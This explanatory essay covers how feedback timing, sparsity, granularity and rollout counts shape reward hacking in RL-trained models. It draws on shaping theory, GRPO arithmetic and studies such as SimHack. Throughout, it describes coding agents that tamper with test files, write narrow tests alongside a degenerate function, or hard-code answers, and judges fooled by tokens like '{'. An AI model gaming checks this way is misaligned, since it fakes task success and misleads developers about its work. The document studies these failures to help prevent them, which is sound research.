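# How the Timing and Granularity of Feedback Affect Reward Hacking

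## What can be changed about when and how feedback arrives?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. It has produced strong game-playing programs and robot controllers. It has also become a standard stage in training large language models since 2022, when OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT.

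The score only approximates what the developers want, so a system can earn a high score in a way its developers would reject if they understood it. Researchers call this reward hacking. Developers usually respond by noticing the bad behaviour and changing what the score rewards, which *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls "patching". But developers also decide when the score arrives, how often they give one, whether it covers a single action or a whole attempt, and how many attempts accumulate before the system changes. They often make these choices for cost or convenience, though each can affect whether the system finds a loophole during training and learns to exploit it routinely.

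### A coding agent and its training loop

Suppose a language model repairs software. It receives a copy of the code and a bug report, such as one saying that a date-conversion function fails in leap years. It can open and edit files and run commands. When it submits its work, ten unit tests run, each a short program that checks the function's output for one input. The reward is 1 if all ten pass and 0 otherwise.

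OpenAI's *Part 1*, from its introductory course on reinforcement learning, defines the standard terms. The policy is the rule the system uses to choose its actions, which here is the language model. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text and draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same bug report can lead to quite different attempts. An episode is one complete attempt, and a rollout is an episode drawn from the policy for training.

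An episode consists of steps, and researchers can partly choose what counts as a step. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats each token, a word or fragment of a word, as a separate action. For agents that use tools, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) treats the model's whole message at each turn as the action. The coding agent's steps are also whole messages, each containing a command and followed by the computer's reply. Such episodes are long. In one software-repair setup that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per episode.

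The return is the sum of rewards from a given step onwards:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes rewards count less the further ahead they are. Suppose the coding agent takes 64 steps and the tests give a reward of 1 at the last step. The return at the first step is about 0.53 if γ is 0.99, about 0.0013 if γ is 0.9, and 0 if γ is 0. Training for language models usually sets γ to 1, so the first step gets the full reward. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that the score applies to the whole response and there is no principled reason to count its early tokens for less. Lambert adds that discounting may become relevant again for agents, whose steps are distinct decisions with their own consequences.

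Policy-gradient methods, the family that dominates language-model training, turn scores into changes in the model. Their common core is:

$$\text{change in } \theta \;\propto\; \Psi \times \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here θ is the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and π is the probability that the model gives to action a in situation s. The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make this action more likely. Ψ is a number for how well things went, and the update makes the action more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if it is negative. OpenAI's *Part 3* describes the simplest form of the routine, which collects a batch of episodes with the current policy, makes one update, and repeats.

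The crudest choice for Ψ is the total reward of the episode. OpenAI shows that rewards from before an action can be left out of the sum, since they only add noise. Most methods also subtract a baseline, the score expected in that situation (some use the average over several attempts at the same task). The result, called the advantage, measures how much better than expected an action or a rollout turned out.

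This arithmetic doesn't identify the action that made the tests pass. If the whole episode gets one final score, with no discounting and a single baseline, all 64 steps receive the same credit, whether a step repaired the leap-year rule, listed a folder for no purpose, or tampered with a test.

### From loophole to habit

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a small environment where reward hacking can be defined exactly. A model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. It can write to both its solution file and the file containing the test. The proxy reward, which is used for training, is 1 if the test passes. The true reward, which is never used for training, is 1 only if the expression solves the original puzzle. A rollout is a hack if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0. The model can hack by rewriting the test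 so that it always returns "true", or by changing the target to a number it can reach.

The bug-fixing agent has the same loophole if it can write to its test file. It can delete the check in one edit, so this is a single-step exploit. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish such cases from multi-step exploits, in which the high return requires at least two steps together and neither is enough alone. Their coding example also applies to this agent. Suppose the developers ask it to write the ten tests first, and a grader checks that each test is correct but not that the ten cover the problem. The agent writes ten tests whose right answer is always "invalid date", then writes a function that returns "invalid date" for every input. Together, the tests and the function earn full marks, but the function would fail a proper set of tests, and the agent would gain nothing from its narrow tests if it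 then wrote a function that solved the problem.

Whether a reward hack is single-step or multi-step depends on where one step ends. Farquhar and colleagues end a step when the policy receives a reward or any response from the environment that it could take into account. An agent that writes both the tests and the function in one message has therefore carried out a single-step exploit, but the same exploit would be multi-step if the agent received such a response between writing the two. Farquhar and colleagues expect the multi-step version to be harder for an overseer to catch, partly because early steps can spoil the evaluation of later ones.

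For training to teach either kind, three things have to happen.

1. The reward pays for the exploit: the proxy gives it a higher score than what the policy would otherwise do. Unit tests are prone to this because, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out, automatic checkers are objective but narrow, and they ignore how the model reached its result. If the test file is read-only, deleting the check pays nothing.
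2. The policy samples the exploit. Training learns only from what the policy does, and a loophole that no rollout enters has no effect on the weights. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, stress that a language model does not explore from scratch. Its earlier training fixes which behaviours have a realistic chance of turning up.
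3. The update reinforces the exploit: the advantage is positive and reaches the actions that made up the exploit. This can happen without any intent in the reward's design, since traits that merely correlate with reward also grow, as *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes.

Reinforcement makes the exploit more likely in the next batch, so the process is self-reinforcing once all three conditions hold. Removing any one condition stops training from teaching the exploit. The exploit can still occur, because a model can carry over a habit from earlier training or from another task. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their own method.

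### Six settings that are easy to confuse

The table gives two settings of each lever for the coding agent, with the conditions that the lever can touch directly.

| Lever | One setting | Another setting | Conditions it can touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay within the episode | A score right after each edit | A score only at step 64 | Reinforcement |
| Delay before the verdict | Tests report in seconds | A human reviewer reports after a week | Payment, reinforcement |
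| Sparsity | 1 point if all ten tests pass, otherwise 0 | A tenth of a point for each test that passes | Payment, sampling, reinforcement |
| Granularity | One score for the whole episode | A separate score for every edit | Reinforcement, and payment if a new judge supplies the scores |
| Rollouts per update | 16 attempts, then an update | 1,024 attempts, then an update | Sampling, reinforcement |
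| Refreshing the judge | The same ten tests throughout | New tests after every 50 updates | Payment |

The discount factor, γ, acts on delay within an episode, which is the number of steps between an action and the reward for it. A week's wait for the reviewer comes after the episode ends, so it adds no steps and does not discount the reward. When γ is 1, early steps get full credit even after a long delay within the episode, but that credit is mixed with the effects of everything the agent did afterwards. Lowering γ shortens the optimization horizon, the number of future steps whose reward counts towards an action. At the extreme, called myopic optimization, the ten lazy tests get no credit from the lazy function that follows.

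Feedback for training can also be confused with information for the agent. A coding agent that runs the tests itself at step 20 reads the results and may change its approach. Unless those results also enter the reward, they are only an observation and don't shorten the delay of the training signal.

A reviewer who takes a week to score a patch may spend that time reading it, or may put it into service and watch for failures. Either can change what is rewarded. A careful reader can notice a missing check, while watching for failures makes the score depend on events that the agent may be able to influence. Farquhar and colleagues allow an overseer's approval to draw on prediction markets or entire research projects, as long as it does not use the actual outcome of the agent's action. If the delay brings neither better judgement nor new evidence, it does not change what is rewarded.

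Delayed feedback gives the policy time to change. Lambert describes systems in which some processors generate attempts while others update the model, so an update may use attempts from an older version. The software compensates by reweighting each old action according to how likely the current policy would be to take it, and limits the weights to keep training stable. By the time feedback on an instance of tampering arrives, the policy may already tamper more often or have stopped.

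Delay and sparsity are also separate problems, and *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists them as such. A tenth of a point per passing test, given at the end of the episode, is late but dense, because most attempts earn something. A point for any edit that makes a failing test pass is immediate but can be sparse, because most edits don't. Sparsity is the only lever in the table that affects all three conditions regardless of who does the scoring. Partial credit rewards new things, including partial cheats. It also gives the update differences in reward to learn from when no attempt fully succeeds. And it can lead the policy through small, rewarded improvements to behaviour it would almost never have produced at the start, which Clay and colleagues argue is how reinforcement learning can teach a language model something new. Their argument concerns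 correct rewards, but the same mechanism brings a loophole within reach if the small improvements lead towards it.

Granularity is the size of the unit that receives a score. Zhang's hierarchy of units, from largest to smallest, is episode, turn, segment and token. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result, while process supervision gives feedback on the intermediate steps, often from a process reward model that scores each one. Zhang notes that when a failed episode gets a single outcome score, one wrong command at turn 3 receives the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) splits the problem into how much of the episode's credit each action deserves and how to spread that share over the action's tokens. Errors in the second part can be easy to miss. If the training software averages over all tokens in a batch, an action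 with a long message carries more weight than a short one with the same credit.

Credit can be assigned more finely without adding a new source of reward. Some methods divide the result of the ten tests among the 64 steps, for instance by estimating what would have happened without a given edit. This changes what the update reinforces without changing which outcome is rewarded. Other methods add a second judge that grades each edit on sight, and the policy can exploit that judge's blind spots.

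Changing the number of rollouts per update doesn't change the reward for each attempt. An attempt that deletes a check scores 1 whether the batch holds 16 attempts or 1,024. A larger batch gives the current policy more chances to find the deletion before its next update. It also makes the advantage estimate less noisy, which matters most when nearly all scores are 0 or 1. If the total number of attempts in the run is fixed, however, a larger batch means fewer policy updates rather than more attempts.

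Refreshing the judge means patching it on a schedule. Developers look at what the agent has been doing and add tests that detect the "invalid date" trick, so it no longer earns reward. Until then, the loophole remains and every training update can strengthen the agent's use of it. Farquhar and colleagues object that patching works only if the overseer can recognise the bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues add that a judge and a policy that adapt to each other may settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. Frequent refreshing therefore helps to the extent that each new version of the judge detects something the old one missed.

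In practice, these properties of feedback tend to change together. For example, replacing the final test run with a reviewer model that scores every edit shortens the delay within the episode, makes the reward less sparse, and makes the feedback finer-grained. It also replaces the judge with one that has different weaknesses. If cheating then falls, any of these four changes could be the reason, so testing the effect of one requires holding the other three constant.

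## What goes wrong when progress is rewarded along the way?

A coding agent that is rewarded only for passing all ten tests may never earn a reward. If every attempt in a batch scores 0, every advantage is 0 and the agent learns nothing from the update.

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) uses a bit-flipping puzzle to illustrate how fast this problem grows. The agent starts with a random row of zeros and ones and can flip one digit per step. Each step scores −1 unless the row matches a random target. With 40 digits there are about a trillion possible rows, and an episode lasts only 40 steps, so an agent that begins by acting at random will almost never receive anything but −1. DQN, a standard algorithm that learns to estimate the return of each action, solved the puzzle only up to 13 digits. Techniques that push an agent towards unfamiliar states don't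 help, because no agent could visit that many. Scoring each step by the distance between the row and the target helps because every flip then brings the row one digit closer or takes it one further away, which gives the agent something to learn from in its first episode.

Researchers call this reward shaping. Training uses R + F, where R is the original reward and F is a bonus for progress. In the puzzle, progress is easy to define, and the bonus directly rewards getting closer to the target. In other tasks, agents have found ways to collect the bonus without getting closer to the goal.

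### The bicycle and the boat

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Their explanation, quoted in Klassen's (2016) university lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, was that the reward function rewarded this behaviour. On each lap of a circle with a 50-metre radius, the agent earned reward for getting about 100 metres closer to a distant goal and lost none of it when it rode back.

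OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a similar loop in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people think the goal is to finish the race quickly, but players score by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced and included the game in an internal benchmark. The trained agent instead circled in an isolated lagoon, repeatedly knocking over three targets just after they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored 20 percent more on average than human players, and more than it could have earned by completing the course normally.

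Both agents had learned behaviour that scored better than the intended behaviour, so more training would only have made them better at circling. Such mistakes also appear in later work. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied eight simple sanity checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them.

The two cases differ in where the loophole came from. Randløv and Alstrøm added a bonus to a task that already had a clear goal. In the boat race, the game's score doesn't directly reward progress around the course, so the targets were more the reward itself than an addition to a sound one, although DeepMind (2020) describes them as a shaping reward that drew the agent away from finishing the race. The difference affects which repair could work, because the best-known repair for shaping takes the original reward as given.

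### Bonuses that cancel around a loop

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses a designer can add without changing the best policy. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any estimate of how promising the state is. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is then the change in potential:

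$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the discounted bonuses add up to:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The sum telescopes, meaning that each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term on the right shrinks towards 0 as the episode gets longer. If γ is 1, the theorem assumes that every episode eventually reaches a final state, whose potential the designer sets to 0. Either way, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the agent started and not on its actions.

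The same holds from any later state onwards. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following some policy. With the bonus added, it becomes:

$$Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) - \Phi(s)$$

The subtracted amount is the same for every action available in s, so the best action stays the same. Klassen points out that this equation holds for every policy, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

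In a small example from Klassen's slides, a bicycle starts at the first of four positions in a row, with the goal just beyond the fourth. Each move left or right loses 1 point, the final move into the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. A naive designer adds 3 points for every move to the right. A designer who uses potentials sets them at 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions and 9 for the goal, so a move to the right still adds 3 points but a move to the left now subtracts 3. The goal can have a potential of 9 instead of 0 because it is the only place where an episode can end. The table gives the total for a direct ride and for rides with detours, where each detour is one move right and one move back.

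| Ride | Original reward | With 3 points per move right | With the potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One detour, then the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Ten detours, then the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 |

With the naive bonus, each detour adds 1 point, so the agent always scores higher by postponing its arrival. With the potential-based bonus, each detour subtracts 2 points, as it did originally, and every total is the original plus 9. Both bonuses add the same amount for the direct ride and give feedback equally often, differing only in how they score going back.

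It is easy to leave out the γ in the definition, but doing so reopens the loophole. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the designer rewards only the difference in potential. An agent that takes a detour then gains 3 points for moving right and loses 3 for moving back, but the loss comes one step later and counts for only 2.7, which leaves a net gain of 0.3. When the definition includes γ, the move right earns 2.7 and the two amounts cancel.

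Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added bonus makes a worse policy optimal in at least one environment. Such a bonus may still be harmless in a particular task, for example because the agent cannot repeat the rewarded step, but the designer has to establish that.

Wiewiora explains the result another way in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. For several common algorithms, a learner that receives potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one that receives no bonuses but starts with the potentials as its initial value estimates. The bonuses therefore work like a first guess about which states are good, and experience can later correct that guess.

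### What the theorem leaves open

Under the theorem, a potential-based bonus leaves the optimal policy of the original reward unchanged, whatever that policy is. If circling in the lagoon is already the best way to score in CoastRunners, it remains the best way after the bonus is added. Such a bonus would have worked for the bicycle, whose original goal was sound, but the boat would first have needed a reward for finishing the race.

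The choice of potential also affects learning speed. Klassen notes that if the potential of each state equalled the best return obtainable from it, the shaped values would all be 0 and learning would be easy. Designers have to approximate that potential. In one test, Ng and colleagues used a grid in which an attempted move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. They set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly minus the number of moves still needed. A poor approximation can do harm, and according to the lecture notes *Reward shaping*, a potential-based bonus may lengthen training as well as shorten it. The bonus can also change which behaviour the agent tries first. The agent might therefore discover an exploit that the original reward already favours earlier or later than it otherwise would, and the theorem does not determine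 which.

When a language model's training gives every step of an episode the same undiscounted credit, a potential-based bonus creates no exploit, but it doesn't help the model learn either. All attempts at one task start from the same state, so the bonus adds the same constant to each total, and the baseline subtracts it again. To help, the bonus has to be credited to individual steps separately or change the totals, and if it changes the totals unevenly, the theorem no longer applies. *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) credits steps separately using process reward models. One version subtracts each episode's average step score so that the bonuses sum to zero.

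### When the sparse reward did better

Andrychowicz and colleagues tried to avoid progress bonuses. Their method, hindsight experience replay, stores each attempt at least twice, once with its real target and once as if the result it reached had been the target. They compare it to a hockey player who misses to the right of the net and learns from the miss how to score in a net placed further right. With this method, at least half of the stored attempts contain a success, and DQN could solve the bit-flipping puzzle with up to 50 digits. The test for success stays the same and only the target changes, so the agent gets more frequent reward without a second scoring rule to exploit.

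They then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box to a target position, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and pick up a box and hold it in the air. The sparse reward was 0 if the object was within a fixed distance of the target and −1 otherwise. DDPG, a learning algorithm suited to continuous movements, solved none of these tasks with the sparse reward alone, but solved all three almost perfectly when hindsight replay was added.

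Next they replaced the sparse reward with several simple scores based on the object's distance from its target. With these, the arm failed at all three tasks, with or without hindsight replay. Rescaling the distances, capping large ones and adding a term to draw the gripper towards the object made no difference.

Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest two reasons. A score based on distance at every step is quite different from the test for success, which is whether the object is near the target at the end. The score also penalizes clumsy attempts. An arm that can't yet control a box is likely to knock it further away, and in some runs the agent learned not to touch the box. Unlike the bicycle reward, this score penalized movement away from the goal, and that penalty discouraged the agent from practising.

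The result doesn't contradict the theorem, because Andrychowicz and colleagues replaced the success reward with the distance scores instead of adding a potential-based bonus to it. They also tried only simple formulas. They mention another team that taught a robot to stack bricks with a reward made of five carefully weighted terms, and they concede that every task has some reward that makes it easy. But they object that finding that reward can take nearly as much expertise as programming the behaviour by hand.

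Hindsight replay requires the designer to name a target that any given outcome would have met. This is simple for the position of a box but much less obvious for a half-finished software patch. The method also didn't solve every exploration problem. In the box-lifting task, half of the training episodes started with the box already in the gripper.

### Praise that adds up

When a person trains an agent by hand, praise can act as a progress bonus. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone studied people who watched an agent and pressed one key to reward it and another to punish it. In data from two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 people gave more reward than punishment, including several whose Tetris-playing agents averaged less than one cleared line per game.

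Generous praise becomes a problem when the agent counts future praise in full (a discount factor, γ, of 1) and reaching the goal ends the episode. If the agent can return to an earlier place and receive more praise than criticism along the way, it can repeat the loop forever. Knox and Stone call these loops positive circuits. Their return is infinite, so it exceeds any finite reward for reaching the goal. Discounting makes the return finite but may not remove the problem. When γ is 0.99, a loop that earns an average of 0.5 per step has a return of 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50, which can still exceed what the agent expects from finishing.

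Knox and Stone first tested this on a standard problem in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. From the feedback of 19 trainers, they built 19 models that predicted each person's praise, then trained agents on these predictions with different values of γ. At γ = 1, the agents trained on all 19 models got the worst possible result, failing to reach the goal within the 400-step limit. At γ = 0.99, the same happened with 18 of the models. The agents often performed well early in training and then deteriorated quickly. Each model also predicted more total praise for the agent trained at γ = 1 than for the one trained at γ = 0, even though the γ = 1 agent never reached the goal. All five of the failed agents that Knox and Stone watched were going round in circuits.

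Those trainers had given their feedback to agents that considered only immediate reward, so they might have behaved differently with a far-sighted agent. Knox and Stone addressed this in a second experiment, in which online participants trained an agent to cross a small maze while it learned with the γ under test. Fewer agents succeeded as γ rose, and the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was significant (p = 0.0006) despite groups of only seven to ten people. Of the 42 participants, 35 gave feedback containing at least one positive circuit. Some noticed a problem, including one at γ = 0.9 who reported that the robot hardly responded to reward and that only the punishment key worked.

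A short optimization horizon removes the incentive to keep looping, since at γ = 0 the agent gives no weight to praise on the next lap. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) instead sent the agent back to the start whenever it reached the goal and let it count praise from later rounds, so finishing no longer cut off its reward. Success was then about equally common for every γ below 1.

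They also measured what short-sighted agents miss by blocking the route near the goal after the agents had learned it. At γ = 0.99, 9 of 19 agents found another way. At γ = 0.9, 1 of 14 did, and at lower values none did. Agents trained only on immediate praise had learned which moves their trainer liked, while some of the far-sighted agents had learned where the goal was.

But the remedy depended on nearly perfect planning. Performance dropped sharply when Knox and Stone used an algorithm that, like most practical ones, updated nearby states more often than distant ones. They suspect that the praise made familiar states look better with every update, so the agent kept returning to them and rarely discovered states further away.

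### Paying a coding agent for progress

An agent repairing software could exploit a bonus much like the bicycle's. Suppose an edit earns 0.1 points whenever it makes a failing test pass, with no penalty when it makes a passing test fail. The agent can break the leap-year rule and repair it repeatedly, gaining 0.1 each time, until the episode ends. The all-or-nothing reward gives it nothing for doing this. If the developers instead treat a tenth of the number of passing tests as a potential, breaking the rule loses as much reward as repairing it gains. They must also give every ending the same potential, normally 0, so an agent that submits with nine tests passing loses 0.9 at the last step.

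Developers may prefer to let the agent keep that partial credit, but doing so can change which behaviour earns the most reward. Suppose a proper rewrite of the function passes all ten tests 60% of the time and none otherwise, while a list of hard-coded answers always passes nine. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the rewrite averages 0.6 and the list earns 0. With a tenth of a point per test, the rewrite still averages 0.6 but the list earns 0.9, so hard-coding becomes the better policy.

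Partial credit can also make an existing exploit, such as tampering with the test file, easier to learn. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the agent gets nothing for disabling one of several failing checks, so it has to disable all of them by chance in a single attempt. With partial credit, each disabled check adds a tenth of a point, so training can build up the exploit one check at a time.

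## How does training find a rare loophole and spread it?

Without partial credit, training can reinforce an exploit only after the agent completes the whole exploit within a single attempt. The chance of this happening depends on how rare the exploit is and how many attempts the agent makes.

Suppose the coding agent disables all the failing checks in any one attempt with probability p. It avoids doing so in all of N independent attempts with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one exploit is:

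$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-p)^N$$

If p is 0.001, a batch of 256 rollouts has about a 23% chance of containing the exploit, and a batch of 1,024 has about a 64% chance. Over a whole run, much rarer exploits are also likely to appear.

| How often the policy produces the exploit | 256 rollouts | 1,024 rollouts | 76,800 rollouts (300 updates of 256) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 attempts | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
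| 1 in 1,000 | 23% | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5% | 9.7% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 1.0% | 54% |

The largest runs far exceed these numbers. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, reports that one model, Beam, completed more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks of reinforcement learning. At that scale, an exploit that appears once in ten million attempts would turn up about ten times. But a loophole may exist in only one training environment, and Lambert puts the number of environments for current agents at about a million. If 100 million rollouts were spread evenly over a million environments, each would get only 100.

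The formula assumes that p is fixed and the same for every attempt. In practice, p changes with every update, and it can fall before the exploit first appears if training makes honest solutions more common. It also differs between prompts (the task descriptions the model receives), and a batch usually contains several attempts at each prompt. Suppose the loophole exists on 1 prompt in 100 and the policy uses it in 10% of attempts there, so p still averages 0.001. A batch of 16 random prompts with 16 attempts each then has a 12% chance of containing the exploit, compared with the 23% the formula gives. With 1,024 rollouts, the chance rises to only 15% if the batch has 64 attempts at each of 16 prompts, but to 41% if it has 16 attempts at each of 64 prompts.

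If p is 0, extra rollouts don't help. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* shows with a small artificial policy that even a trait that correlated with reward could not spread if none of the possible actions displayed it.

### How much credit a lone success receives

Many language-model experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model makes G attempts at the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with those of the others:

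$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If every reward is 0 or 1 and a fraction q of the group succeeds, the mean is q and the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)). The advantage of a success is therefore:

$$A_{\text{success}} = \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

With 16 attempts, a success has an advantage of 0.26 if 15 succeed and 1 if eight succeed. If only one succeeds, q is 1/G and the formula gives that success an advantage of √(G − 1), or about 3.9. Each of the 15 failures has an advantage of −0.26.

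The calculation uses only the rewards, so an exploit that earns a 1 gets the same advantage as an honest success in the same group. If the coding agent deletes the checks in one attempt and fails in the other 15, the deletion gets the full advantage of 3.9. That drops to 1 if seven of the other attempts repair the function honestly.

These figures assume that there are only two possible rewards, one for success and one for failure, and that the score includes no other terms. Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which lowers the 3.9 to 3.75. Some variants of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation at all, so a lone success among 16 gets only 0.94.

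The advantage of a lone success rises from 3.9 in a group of 16 attempts to 7.9 in a group of 64. But if the software averages the update over the group, that success contributes only 7.9/64, or 0.12, in the larger group, compared with 3.9/16, or 0.24, in the smaller one. If a rare exploit is the only thing that succeeds on a prompt, quadrupling the group size therefore makes the group almost four times as likely to find it but halves the effect of each discovery. On average, each update pushes about twice as hard towards the exploit, while each attempt contributes about half as much. Larger groups should then let the exploit take over after fewer updates, though not necessarily after fewer attempts. This is only a rough guide, since the optimizers that apply the updates usually rescale them.

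### Predicting when hacking takes over

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied how such settings affect reward hacking in 325 GRPO training runs. They used 33 recipes, each a combination of starting model, prompt order, learning rate, number of rollouts and other settings. The models were two small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, and the tasks were LeetCode programming problems. The runs produced more than 19.3 million rollouts and took about 9,000 GPU hours.

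Each run had one of two loopholes. In 305 runs, the model was told that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its solution but wasn't shown the function. It could write its own run_tests() and earn full reward by passing it. In the other 20 runs, the model could earn full reward by passing just the examples in the prompt, so it could hard-code their answers. In both cases, code that compiled earned 0.5 points, and passing either the real tests or the loophole's weaker check earned another 3.

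By default, each update used 256 rollouts, 16 for each of 16 prompts. Deng and colleagues also tried larger groups, up to 64 rollouts per prompt and 1,024 per update. They defined onset as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts were hacks. In the runs with run_tests(), a correct solution also counted as a hack if the model had written weak tests for it, such as tests that a trivial placeholder would pass.

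Increasing the number of rollouts per prompt could make onset earlier, which Deng and colleagues attribute to the higher chance of discovering a rare hack. But they count onset in training steps, and a step with 64 rollouts per prompt uses four times as many attempts as a step with 16. If onset moved from step 120 to step 60 (invented numbers), it would still come after twice as many attempts. The finding therefore shows that larger groups can make hacking dominant after fewer updates, as the rough calculation also suggests, but not that a developer with a fixed number of rollouts should prefer smaller groups.

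The order of the prompts also affected the onset of hacking. Developers often start with easy problems, but onset came earlier in runs that did so than with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that starting with easy problems leaves the difficult ones for late in training, when few correct solutions compete with the hacks.

The initial hacking rate didn't determine onset. One model that hacked more before training took much longer to reach it, while a model that rarely hacks at first may discover the exploit and amplify it quickly. Onset also varied between repeated runs of the same recipe. Li's May 2026 report for the AI company Prime Intellect, *Systematic reward hacking and prime sprints*, had put more weight on the starting point. According to Deng and colleagues, Li found that the initial frequency of hacking is informative about onset but that training dynamics are also important.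 The two findings are compatible because a higher initial frequency gives training more hacks to reinforce from the first update, but their later growth depends on the learning rate, the prompt order and how well honest attempts score. Comparing two different models changes several of these factors at once.

Deng and colleagues therefore built a simulator, SimHack, that takes the whole recipe into account. For each prompt, it stores the probabilities of three kinds of behaviour: correct, hacking and other. The starting values for the run_tests() problems come from 1,024 attempts per prompt by the model before reinforcement learning. Each simulated training step then works as follows:

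1. SimHack selects prompts in the order the recipe prescribes and draws a behaviour at random for each rollout.
2. It compares each rollout's reward with the others on the same prompt, much as GRPO does.
3. It adjusts the probabilities on all prompts, including those it didn't select, since learning to hack one problem can make hacking more likely on another.

Deng and colleagues fit the size of these adjustments to real training runs. Because the simulator contains no language model, once it is fitted they can test a new recipe on an ordinary processor with very little computation.

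In the main test, SimHack was fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, all with one recipe, and then used to predict the onset for eight recipes with the larger model. Compared with ten real runs per recipe, the median onset predicted from 100 simulations was off by 11.3% on average. Using five of the real runs to predict the median of the other five gave an average error of 23.5%. SimHack also ranked the recipes better, with a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual order, against 0.67 for the five real runs.

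The average includes one recipe, with a lower learning rate, on which both methods had an error of exactly 0. This is probably because its runs never reached onset, and Deng and colleagues record the final step in such cases. Without this recipe, the average error is 12.9%. The method also needs example runs in the same environment and a detector that recognizes the hack, so it can predict when a loophole will take over only if developers already know about the loophole.

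Developers can still use it to choose a safer training recipe. Deng and colleagues wrote several prompt orders by hand, picked the four that looked best in simulation, and trained the real model on them. The onset of hacking came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders. Before onset, the rate of correct solutions without hacking was also 4.7% higher in relative terms.

### Which loophole wins

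Each run in SimHack had one planted loophole, but a real judge may have many. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) asked which loophole a policy would exploit first. Their judges were language models that compared answers to maths problems with the correct answers. Such judges sometimes accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as correct.

Lyu and colleagues proposed to multiply two numbers that developers can measure before training: how often the policy produces a pattern (its propensity) and how often the judge wrongly accepts it (its false-positive rate). Multiplying the result by the number of rollouts per update gives what they call exposure:

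$$\text{exposure} = N \times \text{propensity} \times \text{false-positive rate}$$

One of their judges accepted "{" on 63% of problems. If a policy wrote "{" in 4% of the 256 responses in each update, its exposure would be about 6.5 rewarded responses per update. At 0.3%, the exposure would be about 0.5.

Lyu and colleagues studied 14 such patterns with a Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters. The untrained model hardly ever produced them, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on examples containing them. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of these examples, and the researchers rotated the shares across three versions of the model so that a pattern's frequency didn't depend on how well it fooled the judges. They then ran GRPO for 300 updates, each with eight responses to each of 32 problems, using the judge's verdict as the only reward.

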